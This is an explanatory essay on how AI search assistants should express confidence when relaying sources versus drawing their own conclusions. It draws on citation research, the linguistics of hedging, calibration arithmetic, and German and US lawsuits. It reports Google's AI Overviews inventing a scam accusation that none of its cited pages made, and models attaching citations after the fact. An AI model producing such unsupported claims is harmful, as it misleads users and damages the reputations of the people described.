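# Should an AI assistant hedge differently when it draws its own conclusion than when it points to sources?

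## How assistants answer from sources, and what a hedge is

A search assistant is a program that looks up web pages in response to a question and writes a reply from what it finds. Google's AI Overviews, the short summaries that appear above the ordinary search results, are the example most people have seen. Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude do much the same when their search tool is on.

An assistant that answers from sources can list links to pages, relay information from one of them, or draw its own conclusion from several. Listeners treat these acts differently when people do them. A librarian who fetches a medical textbook hasn't given medical advice, and a friend who reads a paragraph of it aloud hasn't quite done so either. It is much less clear whether an assistant should vary the confidence it expresses, or its wording, depending on which of these it is doing.

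### From a question to a cited answer

Google and Anthropic both publish developer guides that explain, step by step, how their assistants use search, and the two processes are nearly the same. A language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it) receives the user's question and permission to search. The model first determines whether a search would help. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* guide, Claude searches for news, prices and other things that change, and answers questions about settled facts directly. Some replies therefore use no web sources.

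If the model searches, it writes the queries itself, often several at once. In an example from Google's guide for website owners, someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model may search separately for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The search engine returns pages, and their text is added to the model's input along with the question. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude first writes code to filter out irrelevant results. Engineers call the whole process retrieval-augmented generation.

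Citation marks are made from data attached to the finished text. In an example from Google's developer documentation, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. The reply has two sentences, one on Spain beating England and one on Spain's record fourth title. An attached record links characters 0 to 56 to an Al Jazeera page and characters 57 to 124 to a page from UEFA, the tournament's organiser. An app can turn that record into clickable marks, but the record has no field for Al Jazeera's confidence or the model's.

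Anthropic's version adds an excerpt of up to 150 characters from the cited page. In its sample reply, Claude gives the birth date and birthplace of the mathematician Claude Shannon and cites Wikipedia. The excerpt includes the date but ends before any town appears, so a reader who wanted to check the birthplace would have to open the page.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) explains that some systems write the answer first and then look for a page to cite, so the citation can't show where the answer came from. Having the model write the citations along with the answer may work better, but isn't guaranteed to.

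Citation support means that the cited page backs the sentence. Citation faithfulness means that the model drew the sentence from that page, rather than attaching the page afterwards. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can cite a page that confirms it without having used the page, which gives the citation support but not faithfulness.

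*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) shows that a model can change its citation without changing its answer. A small open model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film, and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary instead. On questions based on Wikipedia, roughly one citation in seven switched to the text containing the planted words. The model is far smaller than those behind commercial assistants, so that rate may not apply to them.

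Support is enough for a reader who only wants to check a claim, but faithfulness also matters when the assistant's wording implies that the page is its reason for making the claim.

### Four answers to one question

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) arranges information tools along a line and defines five operating points on it. Search engines are at one end, returning snippets with links and leaving the reader to combine them. Language models are at the other, combining and reworking material without reliable citation. The spectrum tracks how far the text has moved from its sources, but for hedging it also matters whose claim the text presents. An assistant can rework a page heavily and still credit all of the result to its publisher, or copy a sentence almost exactly and state it as fact.

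An invented example makes the difference easier to see. Suppose a woman of seventy, who takes tablets for high blood pressure, asks an assistant whether she should take velorin for night-time leg cramps. (There is no such product as velorin, and the pages and answers below are invented too.) The search turns up two pages. The first is a university clinic's report of a trial, and it is tentative:

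> People who took velorin had fewer night cramps than people who took a placebo. The trial was small, and velorin may not help in general.

The second comes from a national medicines agency, and it is firm:

> Velorin raises blood pressure. People who take medicine for high blood pressure should not use it.

Here are four replies the assistant could give.

| Form | What the woman sees |
|---|---|
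| Pointing | Links to the clinic's report and the agency's page, with no answer |
| Relaying | "A university clinic found fewer night cramps with velorin in a small trial, but cautions that it may not help in general. The medicines agency says people who take medicine for high blood pressure should not use it." |
| Bare cited sentence | "Velorin reduces night-time leg cramps.¹" (the ¹ opens the clinic's report) |
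| Synthesis | "Velorin isn't worth the risk for you." |

Neither the clinic nor the agency weighs the cramps against the blood pressure on its page, so the judgement in the last row is the assistant's own. The assistant cites nothing for it in this version, but the judgement would still be its own even if it cited both pages.

A bare cited sentence is grammatically an assertion, which makes the speaker, here the assistant, answerable for its truth. But the citation mark suggests that somebody else is answerable, so the woman can't tell from the sentence alone whether the assistant vouches for the claim or is passing it along. The sentence also drops the clinic's caution. This report uses the term attribution drift for this change, in which a source's attributed or tentative claim turns into plain fact. Google's football example is also a bare cited sentence, and Anthropic's sample about Shannon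 comes close, since it opens with "Based on the search results", which names no particular source. The form hardly matters for a football score, but it might for velorin.

Companies already let confidence influence the form of a reply, which is a sort of hedge even when the reply expresses no doubt in words. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes AI Mode, then an experimental, more conversational kind of search. When Google's systems lacked high confidence in the quality of a generated answer, AI Mode would generally show ordinary web results instead.

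### What a hedge does

A hedge, in the ordinary sense, is wording that weakens a claim or the speaker's commitment to it. Linguists often start from a classification in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse* (Prince, Frader and Bosk, 1982). The paper studied how doctors in a pediatric intensive-care unit talked to one another, and found a great deal of medical uncertainty as well as emotional and ethical uncertainty.

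In their scheme, *approximators* change the content of the claim. "Velorin cuts cramps by about a third" is true of a wider range of results than the same sentence without "about". *Shields* leave the content alone and change how far the speaker stands behind it. A plausibility shield marks the speaker's own doubt: "I think velorin reduces cramps." An attribution shield gives the claim to another person: "According to Dr X, velorin reduces cramps." (Some later linguists doubt that approximators and shields stay apart in real conversation, since a vague claim also protects the person who makes it. The difference between the two shields is the one that matters here.)

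When an assistant writes "According to the clinic, velorin probably reduces cramps," the word "probably" expresses the clinic's confidence, not the assistant's. The sentence would be just as accurate whether the assistant had strong reasons to agree with the clinic or to think it wrong.

In *Hedging in discourse*, the philosopher van Elswyk also observes that a speaker can hedge by reporting someone else's belief. Asked which plant wilted, a speaker might reply "Theresa thinks the monstera wilted." That is a weaker answer than "The monstera wilted", yet it entails nothing about the speaker. On van Elswyk's account, a plain statement signals by default that the speaker knows it to be true. A hedge replaces that signal with a weaker one, which can be about the speaker or somebody else. One of his tests is to put "I don't know" in front of the sentence. "I don't know. But I think the monstera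 wilted" sounds fine, while "I don't know. But the monstera wilted" sounds like a contradiction.

Whether a phrase hedges also depends on the question. "I think the monstera wilted" is a hedged answer to "Which plant wilted?" but a direct answer to "Do you think the monstera wilted?" Attributions seem to work the same way. If a user asks what the medicines agency says about velorin, "The agency says it raises blood pressure" is a direct answer. The same sentence is a weaker answer if the user asks whether velorin raises blood pressure. Counting the "according to"s in an assistant's replies is therefore a poor measure of how much it hedges.

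In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto sorted fifty expressions of certainty and uncertainty for tests on a language model, drawing partly on the 1982 scheme. They put phrases that indicate where information came from in a separate class, because some, like "allegedly", weaken a claim while others, like "they acknowledged", strengthen it. Although hedges usually weaken claims, "According to the medicines agency" may well make a claim sound stronger than it would on its own.

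### Calibration, and what the number is about

Hedges are useful only if they reflect how likely claims are to be true. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence are true. If an assistant says it is 80% sure of each of a hundred claims and 80 are true, it is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are true, it is overconfident, and if 95 are true, it is underconfident.

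In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3, a model long since superseded. They had it answer trivia questions by completing sentences that began "I'm 90% sure it's…", and the completions were right 57% of the time. Because the researchers supplied the phrase, the result shows that the model's accuracy didn't match the confidence in the wording, but it doesn't show how well the model could judge its own answers.

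When an assistant works from sources, a percentage can mean how likely it is that the source makes a claim or how likely it is that the claim is true. Suppose an assistant makes a hundred statements of the form "the agency says such-and-such". Checking shows that 97 of them match the agency's pages and that 85 of the hundred claims are true. A calibrated assistant would then be 97% sure of what the agency says and 85% sure that it is true. A reader who mistakes the first figure for the second will trust the claim too much.

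If a conclusion rests on two independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that both hold is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. When several independent sources agree on a single claim, they can justify more confidence in it than any one of them would alone. An assistant therefore has to judge its confidence in a synthesis separately, because it may be lower or higher than its confidence in the sources.

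### How often people get a written answer

Google said AI Overviews passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. AI Mode is smaller, making up 6.8% of searches in October data from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb, as Goodwin (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*.

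Google shows AI summaries far more often for some kinds of search than for others. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US queries through Google between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Google showed summaries for 13.7% of them. It did so for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest, and for 84.3% of questions beginning with "how". Health queries got a summary 26.6% of the time and politics queries 7.5%. The typical summary cited eight pages (eleven for health), and the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims.

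The overall 13.7% is easy to misread because about half of those trending queries were about sports, for which people often type only a team's name. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found summaries on 97.0% of a different set of 499 English queries. The link between questions and summaries seems more reliable than either total. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found in search data from March 2025 that longer queries and queries phrased as questions produced summaries more often.

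The woman with the cramps is one of them, and she might get any of the four replies. Does the form of the reply change how much confidence the assistant should express? Does it change which claim that confidence applies to: that the agency's page contains the warning, that velorin raises blood pressure, or that she should avoid it? Should the assistant express that confidence in the agency's name or in its own?

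## The view that relaying and concluding call for different hedges

One answer is that the form of a reply does change how an assistant should express confidence, because relaying a claim and drawing a conclusion put the speaker behind different things. Few people have argued this about search assistants directly, but philosophers and linguists have defended most of the steps for human speakers. The argument goes like this:

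1. Anyone who asserts something is answerable for its truth.
2. Anyone who reports that a source says something is answerable for the accuracy of the report.
3. A hedge should fit what the speaker is answerable for.
4. So an assistant that states its own conclusion should express its own confidence in it, and an assistant that relays a claim should say accurately whose claim it is and how firmly the source made it.

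In the case of the woman with cramps, the assistant can write "The medicines agency says people who take medicine for high blood pressure should not use it" without adding "probably", because the agency's page is clear and firm. If it also writes "Velorin isn't worth the risk for you", it needs to show how sure it is. It can't take its level of confidence from either source, because the agency's firm statement covers only blood pressure and the clinic's cautious one covers only cramps.

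### What a speaker answers for

Philosophers often distinguish an assertion's content, which is what the speaker presents as true, from its force, which is how the speaker commits to it. A hedge such as "I think" weakens the force. Benton and van Elswyk, in *Hedged Assertion*, describe this as taking less responsibility for the claim.

Philosophers disagree about what that responsibility consists of. Some think that to assert something is to take on a commitment, such as defending the claim with evidence if someone challenges it. Others hold that a speaker should assert only what they know, and Benton and van Elswyk find the case for this rule strong. Part of their evidence is that "Jane, I believe, left the party, and I know that she did" sounds odd, since a speaker who claims to know has no reason to hedge. On rival accounts, the speaker needs certainty, reasonable belief, or just truth,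 and a few philosophers doubt that any such rule exists. The argument about assistants is compatible with most of these accounts, because on nearly all of them a plain assertion is proper only if the claim itself meets some standard.

The premise about reports mostly follows from the premise about assertions, because a writer who says "the agency says velorin raises blood pressure" is asserting that the agency says so. Linguists who study written texts say that a writer *avers* a claim by putting it forward in their own voice and *attributes* it by presenting it as someone else's. Every attribution also involves an averral. Here the writer attributes the claim about blood pressure to the agency and avers that the agency made it.

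That remaining claim can be wrong regardless of how the drug affects blood pressure. The agency may have written only about high doses, or withdrawn its warning last year. If the assistant saw just a snippet of the page, the right hedge is "the agency appears to say", which expresses doubt about what the page says rather than about the drug.

The wrong verb can stop an attribution from working as a hedge. Van Elswyk points out in *Hedged testimony* that "know" and "learned" can't serve as hedges because they are factive, meaning that they imply the truth of what follows. The same should hold for some verbs common in research reporting, such as "showed". "The clinic showed that velorin reduces cramps" names a source, but anyone who accepts that sentence must also accept that velorin reduces cramps. An assistant that writes it therefore asserts the claim as well as attributing it. "Reported"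 or "says" would leave open whether the claim is true.

### What hedges are for

The third premise, that hedges should fit what the speaker answers for, needs support even though it sounds obvious, because people often hedge for other reasons, such as protecting themselves. Van Elswyk asks whether self-protection could be what hedges are for.

Van Elswyk considers the proposal that a hedge protects the speaker's reputation, so that the speaker gets no credit if the claim is true and no blame if it is false. He objects that listeners would gain nothing from such hedges and would have reason to suspect deception whenever they heard one, so hedging would die out. He objects similarly to the idea that hedges exist to reduce responsibility, though he agrees that they do reduce it. English has other phrases for that purpose. A speaker who says "Don't hold me to this, but the corgi splooted" (lay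 flat on its belly) is trying to escape blame without indicating any doubt about the corgi.

His own view is that a hedge alerts the listener to risk by withdrawing the usual signal that the speaker knows. It also changes what the listener has good reason to believe. "The corgi splooted" supports believing that it did, while "The corgi might have splooted" supports only a weaker belief. So a speaker who knows something but hedges for strategic reasons deprives listeners of grounds for a belief they could have had.

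That is a real danger for an assistant built by a company concerned about legal liability. If it changes the agency's "should not use it" to "may not be suitable for everyone", the woman loses a warning she had good reason to rely on. The softened sentence also misreports the agency, which expressed no such doubt. And a standing notice that AI can make mistakes looks more like an attempt to avoid responsibility than a hedge. The same notice appears under a football score and a wild guess, so she can't use it to tell them apart.

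### When a report works as an answer

Someone indoors asks "Is it raining?", hears "Maria says it is," and picks up an umbrella. They asked about the weather, so they took the reply as an answer about the weather, though one with weaker backing than "Yes." This fits van Elswyk's point that the question decides whether a phrase hedges. If the speaker knew that Maria hadn't looked outside all day, "I only told you what she said" would be a poor excuse, even though it would be true.

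So a person who relays a claim is usually answerable for more than the accuracy of the report. How much more seems to depend on the source. Benton and van Elswyk say that the weaker the evidence a speaker claims to have, the less responsibility the speaker takes on. They count "reportedly" as a hedge because it marks the evidence as coming from a kind of source people typically regard as unreliable. People don't regard a national medicines agency that way. By the same reasoning, though Benton and van Elswyk don't draw this conclusion themselves, a speaker who answers a question by citing an excellent source claims to have strong evidence and should carry much of the responsibility of a plain statement. Relaying would therefore reduce an assistant's responsibility least when it cites the sources it ought to prefer.

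People also draw conclusions from which sources an assistant chooses. The philosopher Paul Grice held that conversation depends on cooperation, and that listeners expect what a speaker says to be informative, well founded, relevant and clear. If the assistant relays only the clinic's trial, accurately and with its cautions intact, the woman can reasonably infer that the assistant found nothing more important to tell her. She may then take something that raises her blood pressure, even though everything in the reply was correct.

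A defender of the view can fix the premise by broadening it, so that someone who relays a claim is answerable for reporting it accurately, for picking a source worth reporting, and for mentioning any serious reason to doubt it. "The agency warns against it, though its page is six years old and I found a newer trial that disagrees" would meet that standard. This change seems right, but picking sources and noticing their weaknesses takes judgement, which in the original argument only conclusions required. A relayed claim therefore has to convey some of the assistant's own confidence too.

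The difference gets smaller but remains. If the agency turns out to be wrong for reasons nobody could have spotted, the assistant has said something false if it wrote "velorin raises blood pressure", but not if it wrote "the agency says velorin raises blood pressure". When the user is asking about the source itself ("What's the official advice on velorin?"), the premise holds in its simple form.

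### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

This argument treats the assistant as a speaker, which many philosophers think is a mistake. If a chatbot can't assert, it isn't answerable for anything, and the argument's first premise is false.

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives arguments for and against the view that chatbots make assertions. One argument for it is that developers train chatbots to give true and informative answers, and people use them because they often do. Chatbots also switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories, and people worry about falsehoods in the factual statements but not in the stories. When challenged, a chatbot will usually defend its claim or take it back, much as a person would. Critics say that chatbots lack the understanding, the beliefs and intentions, or the grasp of other minds that assertion requires.

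A further objection, from the philosophers Butlin and Viebahn, concerns answerability. They argue that a speaker can assert only if listeners can sanction it for saying false things, and a sanction has to be bad for whoever receives it. Users can lower their opinion of a chatbot, and training can make it responsive to their ratings, but neither shows that the chatbot is worse off. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough presses of a complaint button. It responds to criticism, but losing credibility does it no harm, and they see little reason to think current chatbots are different.

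Perhaps, then, somebody else asserts *through* the chatbot. Nickel, who first proposed this in 2013, compares it to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The father is responsible for the request even though the girl makes it. Philosophers call this proxy assertion, and the person behind it the principal. It would help the argument, because a person would then be responsible for every conclusion the chatbot draws.

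If a chatbot is a proxy, it is hard to identify the principal it speaks for. When a phone reads out a text message from your brother, your brother is the principal. When a chatbot composes an answer about velorin, no employee of the company wrote or approved the sentence, or even knows it exists. Williams and Bayne accept that there may be a principal when an organisation endorses its system's output in advance, as a police department might if its AI issued traffic fines. They add that a proxy who merely reads from a script asserts nothing, while one who is free to choose the words makes its own claims about what the principal thinks. Chatbots seem to do more than read from a script, which raises again all the doubts about whether a chatbot can make claims of its own.

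The medicines agency never appointed the assistant to speak for it, so relaying may not be an easier case, even though it has an identifiable author. The agency is no more responsible for a garbled summary than your brother would be if the phone misread his text.

Williams and Bayne take a middle position. A toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "Zoo!" is partway to asserting something, and they propose that chatbots, too, are "proto-asserters" that partly meet some of the conditions for assertion. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that chatbots can't assert. On his account, paradigm assertion passes on knowledge through cooperation, and cooperative speakers have a kind of respect for each other's aims. If chatbots had this respect, we would owe them respect in return. He argues that we owe them none, so they aren't cooperating and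 can't assert. He also considers the reply that a computerised airport announcement informs travellers just as a human one does, whatever we call it. He answers that if no cooperation is involved, it is a different way of passing on knowledge.

Some experimental evidence addresses a narrower question, whether models can tell vouching for a sentence from merely reading it out. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested twelve models on sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." People find this absurd when someone asserts it, although both halves could be true. It stops being absurd if a pupil reads the first half off a worksheet and then adds the second half as a comment. The models' judgements shifted the same way. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the worksheet story raised acceptance of the odd sentence by 53 percentage points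 on average, compared with 6 points for an ordinary sentence.

But the models did not seem to reach their answers by thinking about Robin. Zheng and colleagues asked each model what a speaker could say in various states of belief, then separately asked what a listener should infer from hearing it. The two sets of answers didn't match. In their written reasoning, the models often recited a remembered rule about the puzzle, which philosophers call Moore's paradox. This is decent evidence that a model can handle the difference between asserting and reading aloud as a matter of wording, but it doesn't show that anything in the model vouches for what it writes.

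Much of the argument survives even if chatbots don't assert, including the part about I'd-say-so phrases, because the woman still has to decide what to believe. Van Elswyk separates what testimony gives a listener reason to believe from what it makes the speaker responsible for, and only the second obviously needs a responsible speaker. Almotahari suggests in passing that a language model might be like a reliable clock, which people can learn from without trusting it as a person. Someone who relies on a clock needs to know how often it is right. How often an assistant reports pages correctly may be quite different from how often it draws correct conclusions from them, so its wording should still help her tell which of the two she is relying on. This version of the view, though, is based on the assistant's reliability instead of its responsibility for what it says.

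### A plain sentence with a number after it

The view is easy to apply to "The agency says…" and "I think you should avoid it". It is harder to apply to a sentence that states a claim and cites a source without a phrase like "the agency says", though assistants write such sentences all the time.

An assistant might write "Velorin reduces night-time leg cramps¹", with the note linking to a clinic's page. In a history book, most readers would take a sentence like that as the author's own claim and the note as the evidence. On a search page, where the text next to a link has traditionally been an extract from the linked page, readers could just as naturally take it as the clinic's claim. An assistant making the claim itself should express only modest confidence, because the evidence is one small trial. If it is relaying the claim, it should name the clinic and keep the clinic's caution.

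This sentence fails on either reading, as it has neither. The two readings lead to different judgments when the assistant doubts a firm claim in a source. Suppose the assistant has found good evidence that the agency's warning is out of date, but writes "Velorin raises blood pressure.²" The sentence relays the page faithfully, but it is overconfident as the assistant's own assertion.

One solution is to hold every bare cited sentence to the standard for assertions, since grammatically it is one. This is also the more cautious choice, because a reader who mistakes a relay for an assertion will think the assistant has checked something it hasn't, while the opposite mistake only makes the reader trust the assistant a little less than they might. The other solution is to add a few words saying whose claim it is wherever that matters. Beginning every sentence with "according to" would be tedious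 in an answer with eight sources, but few answers have eight disputed claims. Experiments are needed to show how people interpret citations and phrases like "according to". Courts have had to decide without waiting for the results, and two German courts took up the question within four days of each other.

### The Munich ruling

In LG München I (2026), case 26 O 869/26, the Munich Regional Court I issued an injunction against Google on 28 May 2026 over false statements in AI Overviews. The claimants were a Munich publishing house and a related company that publishes books and magazines. When someone typed the publishing house's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026, anyone who accepted the suggestion could get an AI Overview that began "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It listed signs of the supposed scam,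 such as luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge and frequently changing names and web addresses, and advised victims on what to do.

Google's system had confused the publishers with other companies, though none of the linked pages connected them. The top source was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it didn't mention the publishers.

German law treats someone who publishes a false claim more strictly than someone who only helps others find it. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had treated ordinary search engines more leniently. A search engine has to act only once someone points out an obvious violation, because it can't check every page and the web would be unusable without it. Google asked for the same treatment, arguing that the overview only displayed other people's information, which Google had not adopted as its own.

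The Munich judges disagreed. They found that the overview answered the question in its own words, under headings that appeared on none of the source pages, and added recommendations. "Above all", it contained statements that no source had made. The judges reasoned that Google could have checked these without contacting anyone, by comparing the overview with the source pages. They also held that the special reason for protecting search engines didn't apply, because people can search the web well with links alone. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sums up the reasoning as treating the overview as authorship rather than retrieval.

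Google also argued that sensible users can follow the links and know they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but didn't think it helped Google. German courts already hold newspapers liable for a false front-page headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges applied the same rule to a self-contained overview with no sign that it might be unreliable. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links.

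Much of this matches the philosophical argument. The judges even noticed that if Google wasn't answerable for the synthesis, there would be a gap in the publishers' legal protection, since they couldn't sue the websites for claims the websites had never made.

The ruling differs in two respects, the first of which is how it handles the problem of the missing principal. The court said that an AI-generated opinion is the result of an algorithm and doesn't express anyone's conviction. It still held Google responsible, because Google introduced the system, offers it to users and alone controls its algorithms. The law can therefore hold a party responsible without finding anyone who believes the sentence or deciding whether a chatbot can make assertions.

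The second concerns hedging. One version of the overview said, more cautiously, that there were only "indications" of scams, but the injunction covers that wording too. The hedge would be hard to defend anyway, since there were no genuine indications to report. Google pointed to angry customer reviews, and some of the complaints in the overview may have come from them. But the court found that Google had made those claims its own by reformulating them, and that a few posts by unknown reviewers didn't establish their truth. A sentence such as "Some reviewers on this site complain that paid content never arrived" would have properly relayed the reviews, but the judgment doesn't settle how the court would have treated it.

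The publishers won most of what they asked for, and Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judges didn't decide whether Google has to check an overview only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained and Google still hadn't compared the text with its sources. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported in June that the ruling was not yet final and that Google planned to appeal. Google's spokesperson said the company invests heavily in quality so that the vast majority of overviews are accurate. If a higher court agrees with Munich, Google could switch off the overviews in Germany, as Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) notes, but a company whose whole product is a chatbot wouldn't have that option.

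### Berlin and the United States

On 1 June, in LG Berlin II (2026), a Berlin court reached what looks like the opposite result. A perfume company complained that Google's AI answers named cheap imitations of its trademarked scents and linked to the sellers. The court held that Google wasn't using the trademarks in its own commercial communication, but was summarising other people's pages and providing only the technical means of presenting their content. According to *KI Flash* (2026), a comparison of the two rulings by the law firm SKW Schwarz, the judges thought a reasonably observant user would recognise the answers as a search format built on third-party websites, with a link behind each statement.

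The Munich court treated text with links as Google's own statement, while the Berlin court treated it as Google passing on what others had said. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), from another law firm, finds the two views markedly different and leans toward Berlin's. SKW Schwarz sees no necessary contradiction, which seems the better reading. Using a trademark and damaging a reputation are separate legal wrongs with separate tests. The facts also differed: the perfume answers largely matched the search results below them, while the Munich overview contained accusations that appeared in no source. The outcomes therefore roughly fit the distinction between relaying and concluding.

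Other German courts have been willing to hold companies responsible. Vetrugno lists a Hamburg decision about a chatbot's fabrication and a Frankfurt decision that accepted such liability in principle. In May 2026 a higher court in Hamm found a similar duty under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the question nationally.

Under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, an online service is not treated as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. Social media companies have relied on this for decades. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) contrasts AI Overviews with a platform that merely displays people's posts. If the company's own system wrote a sentence, it is hard to say that somebody else provided it. In *Defamation by chatbot*, the lawyer Krista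 Baughman argues that Section 230 does not protect chatbots.

The facts of her example are much like those of the Munich case. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes how Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling their contracts. The company says these customers had read on Google that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales, and that there was never any such lawsuit. It sued Google in March 2025, and the case was still pending when Baughman wrote. Section 230 would be much more likely to protect an answer that accurately quoted a newspaper's false story, so the difference between relaying and concluding could matter in America too.

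### Why liability doesn't settle how sure to sound

These rulings address a different problem from how assistants should word their answers. The Munich injunction didn't depend on whether Google was at fault, and the court never asked how confident the system was. Even if the system had been 99% sure, with good reason, that the publishers were connected to the other companies, the statement would have been just as false and the publishers would have had the same complaint. Because a court looks at one claim at a time, it doesn't assess calibration, which can only be measured over many claims.

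The law of reputation also protects the people an answer is about, who usually aren't its readers. If an assistant gives the woman bad advice about velorin, it may harm her without damaging anyone's reputation. Other areas of law might help her, but the Munich reasoning doesn't obviously do so.

Liability might even push the wording in the wrong direction. A company worried about lawsuits has a reason to soften any claim that might offend a manufacturer, such as "Velorin raises blood pressure," however well supported the claim is. It has much less reason to soften groundless praise. Softening claims for this reason is the kind of strategic hedging van Elswyk warns about, and it leaves the person who asked the question worse informed.

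## The view that one standard of confidence fits both

On another view, the confidence an assistant conveys should match the probability that a claim is true, whether it asserts the claim or relays it. The woman with cramps has to decide whether to take velorin, and the drug will have the same effect on her whether the assistant warned her in its own voice or quoted an agency. So, the argument goes, she doesn't need to know who is answerable for the warning to make her decision.

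Someone who holds this view can still want the assistant to name its sources. Suppose the assistant finds only a health magazine article, which states without qualification that velorin reduces night-time cramps. Naming the magazine helps a nurse who knows it, because she can apply her own opinion of it. Most readers have no opinion of the magazine and want to know whether velorin works. If the assistant has reason to think such articles are wrong one time in five, on this view it should say so even when it names the magazine.

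Defenders of different hedges could agree with much of this, since they can accept that an assistant should mention any serious reason to doubt a source it relays. The two sides disagree about ordinary sources. If the magazine makes mistakes about as often as other magazines do, a rule about serious reasons for doubt wouldn't require the assistant to mention its error rate. On the one-standard view, the assistant should mention it whenever readers would otherwise trust the claim too much.

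### Misreading the page, or reading a mistaken page

A relayed claim can fail because the assistant misreports the magazine or because the magazine is mistaken. Call the claim that velorin reduces night-time cramps *p*, and define three probabilities:

- *f* is the chance that the magazine really says *p*.
- *r* is the chance that *p* is true if the magazine says it.
- *g* is the chance that *p* is true if the magazine doesn't say it.

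"The magazine says velorin reduces cramps" is right with probability *f*. The probability of *p* itself has two parts. With probability *f* the magazine does say it, and then *p* is true with probability *r*. With probability 1 − *f* the assistant has got the magazine wrong, and then *p* is true with probability *g*. Adding the two gives:

probability of *p* = *fr* + (1 − *f*)*g*

Suppose *f* = 0.9, *r* = 0.8 and *g* = 0.5. I set *g* at 0.5 because an assistant that misread the article has learned nothing about velorin. The probability of *p* is then 0.72 + 0.05, or 0.77. The assistant can be 90% sure of its report but only 77% sure that velorin works.

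Those thirteen points could change what the woman does. If she would buy a month's supply only if she were at least 80% sure it worked, mistaking the first figure for the second would lead her to buy it when she otherwise wouldn't.

By this formula, finding a more reliable source would help more than eliminating misreadings. A value of 0.9 for *f* is plausible, given that Xu and colleagues found cited pages failing to support 11.0% of the claims in AI Overviews. If the assistant never misread anything, the probability of *p* would rise only from 0.77 to 0.80. If it still misread one article in ten but found a source that was right 90% of the time, the probability would rise to 0.86. The value of *g* has little effect here, since raising it from 0 to 1 moves the result only from 0.72 to 0.82.

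An assistant can be more confident that a claim is true than that a source makes it. Suppose the assistant has seen only a snippet and is 60% sure that a page says high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke. That claim is almost certainly true whatever the page says, so *r*, *g* and the probability of the claim are all about 0.99. The assistant should state the claim firmly but hedge about whether the page makes it. A rule that assistants should always sound surer when relaying a claim than when asserting it would require the opposite.

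### Conclusions that need several claims

Suppose the conclusion "Velorin isn't worth the risk for you" depends on three claims: that velorin raises blood pressure, that the rise is big enough to matter for someone on her tablets, and that the relief from cramps is slight. If each claim has a probability of 0.77 and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.77, or about 0.46. So the assistant can be 90% sure that it has reported each page correctly, even though at least one of the claims its conclusion depends on is probably false.

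Independence is a strong assumption, especially if the claims come from the same page. If all three are always true or false together, the chance that all three are true is 0.77. If no two of them ever fail together, at least one fails 69% of the time (three times 23%), so the chance that all three are true is 0.31. An assistant that doesn't know how its claims are related can say only that the chance is between 0.31 and 0.77.

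The chance that the advice is good also isn't quite 0.46, because the assistant might reason badly from three true claims, or the woman might have a good reason to avoid velorin that isn't on any of the pages.

### What agreement is worth

Extra sources for the *same* claim instead raise confidence in it, provided they are independent. Suppose that before reading anything the assistant considers *p* as likely as not, odds of 1 to 1. A source that is right 80% of the time will say *p* with probability 0.8 if *p* is true and 0.2 if it is false. The ratio of those probabilities is four, so hearing *p* from this source multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. A second, independent source that is equally reliable multiplies them by four again, to 16 to 1, or 0.94.

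If the second source copied the first, it would have said *p* whether or not *p* was true, so its agreement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.80.

Often the assistant won't know whether the second source copied the first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it did. Then both sources say *p* with probability 0.72 if *p* is true (halfway between 0.8 and 0.64) and 0.12 if it is false (halfway between 0.2 and 0.04). The odds that *p* is true are 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86, so a 50% chance of copying removes more than half of what the second source would have added if it were independent.

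The typical AI Overview in Xu and colleagues' sample cited eight pages. Eight independent sources of this quality would give odds of 65,536 to 1, which is far more confidence than eight web pages can justify. Eight articles about velorin could easily all describe the clinic's one small trial. An assistant that notices this should tell the reader, "Several sites say velorin helps, but they all rely on one small trial," because a percentage alone wouldn't show that.

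Copying can also be less visible. The same model reads every page, so whatever leads it to misread one article may lead it to misread the next. And if the model learned in training that velorin works, that isn't independent evidence when the training text included the same article.

### Teaching a model to discount bad pages

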